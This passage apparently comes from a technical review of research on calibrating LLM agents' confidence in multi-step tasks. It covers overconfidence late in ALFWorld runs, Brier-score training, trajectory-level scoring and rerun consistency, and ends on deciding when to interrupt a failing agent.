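P(all succeed) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1 succeeded) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2 succeeded) × ...

In the coin example, this correctly gives 1/2 × 1 or 1/2 × 0. These numbers are harder to estimate because few runs get through many steps without a mistake. The product is also only the chance of a run without mistakes, so an agent that can repair its mistakes may succeed more often.

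Lin and colleagues measured this effect in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They counted a step as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal, as measured by a planning program. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.49, but the actual chance of making no mistake in those steps was 0.62. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27. Mistakes tended to cluster in the same runs, so more runs were free of mistakes than the product implied.

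Overconfidence has the opposite effect, making the product too high. Suppose an agent states 0.95 for each of four independent steps but gets each one right only 80% of the time. The product of its stated numbers is 0.81, while the true chance is 0.41, so a gap of 15 points per step grows to 40. In an experiment with chains of four unrelated questions, the average calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the only set of chains where mistakes were measurably linked, overconfidence had about ten times as much effect as the link. A developer who wants to multiply step confidences should therefore check their calibration before modelling how the steps depend on each other.

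### Stated confidence against the step number

An agent can also estimate directly at each step whether the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues tested this with four models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 300 questions that required looking up several articles, with a limit of six steps per question. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did ALFWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps per task.

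The researchers compared each model's forecasts with a baseline that any useful forecast should beat. The baseline used only the number of steps taken so far, and predicted success from how often the agent had succeeded in other runs that reached the same step.

The forecasts did not consistently beat the step number. One measure was the chance that a forecast from a successful run was higher than one from a failed run, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.53 and Llama 0.29, while the step number scored 0.76 and 0.77 for the same two models. Llama's forecasts were worse than guessing because they tended to be higher in failed runs. On the short tasks, Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.59 against 0.56 for the step number, too small a difference to be reliable. Gemini did clearly better than the step number on this measure, but its probabilities were much less accurate.

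On ALFWorld, the step number helps predict success because successful runs finish early, while failing runs continue to the step limit. This also makes it easy for an agent to become overconfident. Suppose 50 of 100 runs will succeed, and 40 of those 50 finish within 40 steps. Only 10 of the remaining 60 runs, or 17%, will succeed. An agent that still forecasts a 50% chance of success for those runs is overconfident by 33 percentage points.

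All four models were more overconfident late in a task than early on. The table gives the average forecast minus the actual success rate, in percentage points:

| | Step limit | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6 | −10 | +29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | +25 | +61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50 | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | +30 | +83 |

For ALFWorld, "early" means the first ten steps and "late" the last ten. Gemini usually finished quickly, so its late figure comes from only 13 forecasts.

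Pooling all the steps into one calibration score hides this pattern. Qwen2.5-32B had an overall calibration error of 0.125, which combined underconfidence at the start with overconfidence at the end. When the researchers fitted a single correction to all its forecasts, the error fell to 0.028, but the late forecasts remained almost as overconfident as before. Someone deciding whether to let a struggling agent continue would need those late forecasts.

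The two ALFWorld models also gave a confidence estimate for each action, and these estimates were too low throughout, especially near the end. A model can therefore be underconfident about its next action and overconfident about the task at the same time, so developers need to test the two estimates separately. The evidence about long tasks comes from two fairly small models in one simulation, and larger models may behave differently.

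### Training on the final outcome

A model might forecast better if developers trained it to. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had Qwen2.5-7B attempt each ALFWorld task six times. At every step, the model stated its confidence that the attempt would succeed. Once the attempt ended, each of those numbers earned a reward based on the Brier score, a proper scoring rule:

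reward = 1 − (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Hathidara tried four variants, each with an extra term to stop the numbers from bunching together or becoming extreme.

Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and the model succeeded about as often as before. Much of the drop in error came from learning that success was rare. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but the successful attempts were short and made up only 5.7% of all steps. The model's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. As Hathidara points out, a model that always gave the average success rate as its confidence would also have almost no calibration error.

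After training, high confidence in an early step was a more useful sign that the attempt would succeed. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Training the model only to state its confidence in the right format produced no such gain.

Hathidara tested separately whether the model had learned to tell easy tasks from hard ones and whether it had learned to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Most of the improvement was in judging tasks, and it appeared at the first step. Before training, in one check with random sampling turned off, the model stated a confidence of exactly 50% at that step on all 64 tasks. After training, its first stated confidence was somewhat predictive of which tasks it would fail.

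Training did not measurably improve the model's ability to compare attempts at the same ALFWorld task. In the first three steps, it scored 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, where 0.5 again means guessing. The comparison is imprecise because only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training. In TextWorld, another text-based game, the model did improve during the first few steps, but the advantage disappeared when all steps were included.

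The training method may explain the difference. When all six attempts at a task end the same way, the model learns about the task but not about what distinguishes a successful attempt from a failed one. Recognising a hard task helps an agent pass it to a person at the start, but doesn't help it notice that a particular attempt has gone wrong and should be restarted.

### Scoring the whole trajectory

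Other methods don't rely on the agent's stated confidence. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used a simple statistical model to judge a finished run from the token probabilities during the run. The model combines 48 measurements, including how confidence changes from step to step, how much it varies within a step, and how confident the agent was at the beginning and end.

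On a set of difficult science questions, this reduced calibration error from 0.45 for stated confidence to 0.10, and raised the score for separating successes from failures from 0.59 to 0.71. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, calibration error fell from 0.66 to 0.03, but the separation score rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. As in Hathidara's experiment, most of the drop in error probably came from learning how often the agent failed.

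The method also depends on having similar runs to learn from. Zhang and colleagues trained one version on simple factual questions. It worked well on other factual questions but had a calibration error of 0.30 on the science questions. They also trained a general version on seven sets of questions, which had a calibration error of 0.12 on GAIA, a set of harder assistant tasks. A version trained on GAIA itself had a slightly higher error, 0.14, but was better at distinguishing successes from failures.

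In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared three kinds of confidence score on tasks such as changing a flight booking or helping a shop's customers. They tested five models on four sets of tasks.

Rerunning the task was often the most informative method. The agent did each task once and then three more times with some randomness, and the researchers measured how much the runs agreed. The best measures of agreement were usually whether another model judged that two runs had reached the same result and whether the runs had used the same set of tools. Among methods that took little compute, asking the agent to assess its own finished run was usually the best.

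How well token probabilities separated successes from failures depended heavily on how the researchers combined them across steps. For Qwen3.5-9B on telephone support tasks, using only the first step gave a separation score of 0.23, while averaging over all steps gave 0.73. Many of these scores are imprecise because each set had at most 200 tasks, but no method was reliable for every model and every kind of task.

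Rerunning a task can also repeat its real-world effects. An agent that books a real flight four times ends up with four bookings, whereas four simulated bookings do no harm. The method therefore suits tasks that an agent can rehearse in a copy of the environment.

### When a warning arrives too late

A score for a finished run can help a user decide whether to trust the result, but preventing a failure requires a warning while there is still time to act on it. In the ALFWorld tests, Lin and colleagues located the first mistake in each run that had one. On average, it came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Each model's stated confidence in the mistaken action averaged about 85%.

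In about 60% of these runs, the agents later got as close to the goal as they had been before the mistake, but at most 10% of the runs succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps the agents used to undo the damage. Harder tasks could also cause both early mistakes and eventual failure, so preventing the first mistake might not have saved all of these runs.

Even an accurate warning of failure isn't enough to decide whether to interrupt an agent, because interrupting may help one run more than another with the same chance of failing. Lin and colleagues therefore propose estimating the expected result of stepping in now minus the expected result of letting the agent continue. Developers can't learn this difference from records of uninterrupted runs alone, because those records don't include what would have happened if someone had stepped in.
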